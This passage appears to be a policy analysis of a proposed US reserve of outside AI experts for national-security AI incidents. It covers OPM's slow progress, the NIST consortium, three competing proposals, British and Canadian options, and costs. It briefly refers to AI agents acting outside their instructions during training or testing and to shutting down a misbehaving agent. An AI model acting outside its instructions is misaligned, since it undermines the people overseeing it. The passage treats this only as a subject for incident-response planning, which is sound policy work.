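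That sentence describes the members only as "non-governmental AI talent", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* calls them "top non-governmental experts". Neither document gives the number of members or explains whether they need clearances, how much notice they get, who pays them or whether they can refuse. Barbee-Garrett (2026) points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the mechanisms are unexplained, and asks on what terms the government would get access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge.

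The reserve is meant to support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed". The military monitoring system that raised a false alarm would clearly qualify. The hospital model is a harder case, because the memorandum does not define those issues. A broad reading is possible, since OPM has to coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department helps protect hospitals and banks. But a government lawyer might need part of the weekend to decide whether a commercial product's wrong answers counted as a national security issue.

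The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the phrase again in its published text. The definition includes technical malfunctions as well as attacks, so it would cover the hospital fault. The phrase may appear in a classified annex, which was due within 90 days. If so, the reserve's emergency role could be much clearer to officials than to the public.

OPM's deadline for initiating efforts was 3 October 2026, and even a planning meeting would arguably have met it. As of early December, OPM does not appear to have announced a launch, invited applications or published terms of service. It may have done some of the work privately, but a researcher who wanted to join would have had no obvious way to apply, and a duty officer could not have counted on the reserve's help.

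Money may be part of the reason, since the whole memorandum depends on Congress providing funds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* calls the reserve the least durable of the government's recent steps on AI talent, because it has neither its own appropriation nor a statute that would protect it from the next president.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is reviewing how companies report AI incidents and how industry and government respond to them (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The Force has 120 days from its first meeting on 15 October to make recommendations (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so they are due by about 12 February 2027.

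### Does it draw on the NIST consortium?

Nothing in the published text connects the reserve to the consortium. The White House memorandum directs OPM to consult defence, energy and intelligence officials, among others, but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. Trump did not address the memorandum to the secretary either.

The administration probably chose to leave NIST out of the reserve. Three days earlier, Trump had signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that directs OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies. The order's section on frontier models lists the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, among the officials to consult, so the administration had considered NIST for work on frontier models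 that week.

OPM could still recruit people from METR or Redwood Research, who fit the description of non-governmental talent, and could ask NIST for introductions. But it would be recruiting them as individuals, and the consortium's agreements contain no terms for calling up individuals, so OPM would have to arrange almost everything from scratch.

The consortium has moved a little closer to emergency work. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback on the document. NIST described only six groups in May, so it seems to have added more since. Members who have debated how to shut down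 a misbehaving agent would be useful in an emergency, and OPM could sensibly look for recruits in this group.

The practices could also make outside experts more useful once they arrive, by advising companies to preserve a model's weights and test environment for as long as an investigation needs them. A developer that followed this advice would still have the model, though the document gives outsiders no right to examine it.

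### Three proposals for a fuller reserve

Three American proposals for a reserve fill in some of what the memorandum omits. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a national AI reserve corps in November 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested a part-time Tech Force Reserve. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, followed in June with a Cleared AI Talent Reserve.

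| | National AI reserve corps | Tech Force Reserve | Cleared AI Talent Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Cleared technical experts from all sectors | Technologists who keep their private-sector jobs | Experts from industry or universities who hold clearances |
| When they serve | In AI crises, with regular joint training | Part-time, for up to 130 days a year | In a crisis, at short notice |
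| Legal status | Special Government Employees | Special Government Employees | Not specified |
| Pay and job protection | Similar to military reservists' | Pay from the pilot's budget | Not specified |
| Source of authority | New programme with political backing | Existing law for a small pilot, Congress for a larger one | A statute, through the annual defence bill |
| Home | White House, Energy, Homeland Security or NIST | Department of War, for the pilot | Defence and parts of the intelligence community |

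The corps comes closest to meeting all six conditions, and it is the only one of the three that explicitly includes joint training and job protection. O'Brien and colleagues think that, of their six recommendations, only the corps might meet the need on its own. It is also the hardest to set up. Their plan leaves open which agency should run it, and that choice would affect who joins. NIST already knows many of the right people, but Homeland Security would find it easier to justify an emergency service.

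Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on the Strategic Reserve's lack of money and dependence on one president. The group would write its own reserve into the defence bill and process clearances in advance, which would save months in a classified emergency. But if the hospital model required every member to hold a clearance, it would exclude many foreign researchers who could have helped without one.

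The Tech Force Reserve is a way to get part-time staff for everyday work. That helps in an emergency because someone who spends every other Thursday at the Pentagon already has a badge, an account and colleagues who know her. But the 130-day limit covers all her government service. If she had spent 120 days on routine projects by October, she would have only ten left for a crisis in November.

Mahmood also gives the only cost figure, suggesting that Congress provide $100 million for pay and clearances in the pilot. He puts the top salary on the government's main pay scale at $195,200, or about $750 a working day. At that rate, paying 1,000 people for 130 days each would cost nearly $98 million, so the sum would suit a large programme of regular work. An emergency reserve could be far smaller. If 60 per cent of members could come when called, the government would need 75 members to fill the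 45 places. Paying each member for ten days a year, to cover training and one emergency, would cost about $560,000. Clearances, equipment, permanent organisers and any compensation for employers would add to this.

The parent programme offers some hope that people would sign up. Mahmood reports that the Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for about 1,000 places. As with the British modelling volunteers in 2020, expressing interest doesn't guarantee that someone will end up doing the work. Tech Force fellows also take full-time posts for a year or two, so interest in the programme doesn't show that senior AI researchers would accept emergency duty alongside another job.

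### Britain and Canada

The published terms of the British grants and the Canadian research programme contain nothing equivalent to a standing reserve. Either country might have an undisclosed arrangement elsewhere in government, for instance in its defence or intelligence services.

Britain could build a reserve more easily than the United States in some respects. DSIT writes the grant contract and also runs UK AISI, so one department could draft the call-up terms, offer them to grantees and call on those who accepted. Given the size of UK AISI's staff, a few dozen members might be enough.

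Canada's grants pass through CIFAR, so adding a call-up term might require changes to several agreements. It would probably be simpler to pay Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii to keep a few staff on call. Fifteen people at an assumed C$20,000 each a year would cost C$300,000, 0.6 per cent of the extra C$50 million the government pledged in June 2026. The institutes' directors could choose whom to send, which would help an official who didn't know the field.

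### What emergency duties could damage

Call-up terms could put good researchers off applying. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications for 60 grants, so it could lose a quarter of them and still have ten for each place, but it might lose the people it most wanted, such as a foreign mathematician who would rather not deal with the security services. NIST has reason to be careful too, since many members apparently did not sign even the 2026 amendment. The safest course is to offer the terms only after an applicant has won a grant or joined, and to make refusing as easy as ticking a box.

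The experts' independence is harder to protect. A professor who helped ministers decide to keep an AI model running in a hospital might later have to judge in public whether they were right. Her terms could bar her from reviewing any incident she had worked on and guarantee her right to publish afterwards, except for secret information. These rules would deal with visible conflicts of interest, but they would do less to stop a researcher from softening her criticism in the hope of being called again.

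A right to refuse can also be hard to use. Barbee-Garrett asks whether taking part in the Strategic Reserve could become an informal expectation of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A small company that depends on government contracts might feel unable to say no, even if its agreement allowed it to. Keeping refusals secret from the officials who award contracts and grants would help, but they may still hear about them because the field is small. This worry is greatest in Canada, where the programme's independence is one of its main attractions.

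Emergency work could change what members of the NIST consortium think they have joined. An Italian university or a Japanese start-up may be happy to discuss measurement with American companies but not to join a body that also supplies staff for national-security crises. Companies might share less if they thought a standards meeting could lead to an investigation. The consortium has already moved somewhat towards security work through its planned national-security groups and its part in the October guidance. A separate agreement, held by another agency, would keep emergency duties away from members who did not want them.

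Some people will also reasonably fear that a finance ministry would treat a reserve as a reason not to hire permanent staff. O'Brien and colleagues argue for surge capacity partly because a government trying to shrink its workforce is unlikely to hire these specialists permanently. A minister could easily reverse that argument and use the reserve to justify cutting posts. But newcomers need permanent staff to brief them, check their work and connect them to the developer. If US CAISI lost five of its 20 or so people, it would be worse at using a reserve of any size.

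The NSPM-11 memorandum at least pairs the reserve with recruitment, since it also directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff. Congress could go further by funding the reserve separately and requiring an annual report on permanent staffing. The report would make staffing cuts easy to spot, though it would not prevent them by itself.

### The case for leaving the networks as they are

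The best argument for doing nothing is that the consortium and the grants already support useful work. Better tests and safer training methods could prevent some emergencies and make others easier to solve. Call-up paperwork would take researchers' time away from that work, for an emergency that may never happen. Experts may also help out of goodwill. METR and Redwood went to OpenAI without a standing obligation, and many scientists in 2020 helped because they wanted to.

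Experts may be less scarce than access to records. In July 2026, the investigators were ready before the records were. A government with little money and attention to spare might do better to secure access to developers' logs and models first, because that would make each adviser on the telephone more useful.

This is a strong case against putting emergency duties into every CRADA and grant. Most members and grantees lack the skills for the Friday case, so the terms would take up their time and give the government almost nothing. It is a much weaker case against a register, which would take one person about a month a year, or against voluntary terms for the few dozen people who have the skills. Those people might answer the phone out of goodwill, but goodwill would not settle their pay, liability or release from work before Saturday morning.

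A right to see a developer's logs probably needs legislation or hard bargaining with companies, while UK AISI and DSIT could seek experts on their own by adding a voluntary clause to the next round of grants. If nobody signed up, they would have lost a few days of drafting and learned that they could not count on their grantees.
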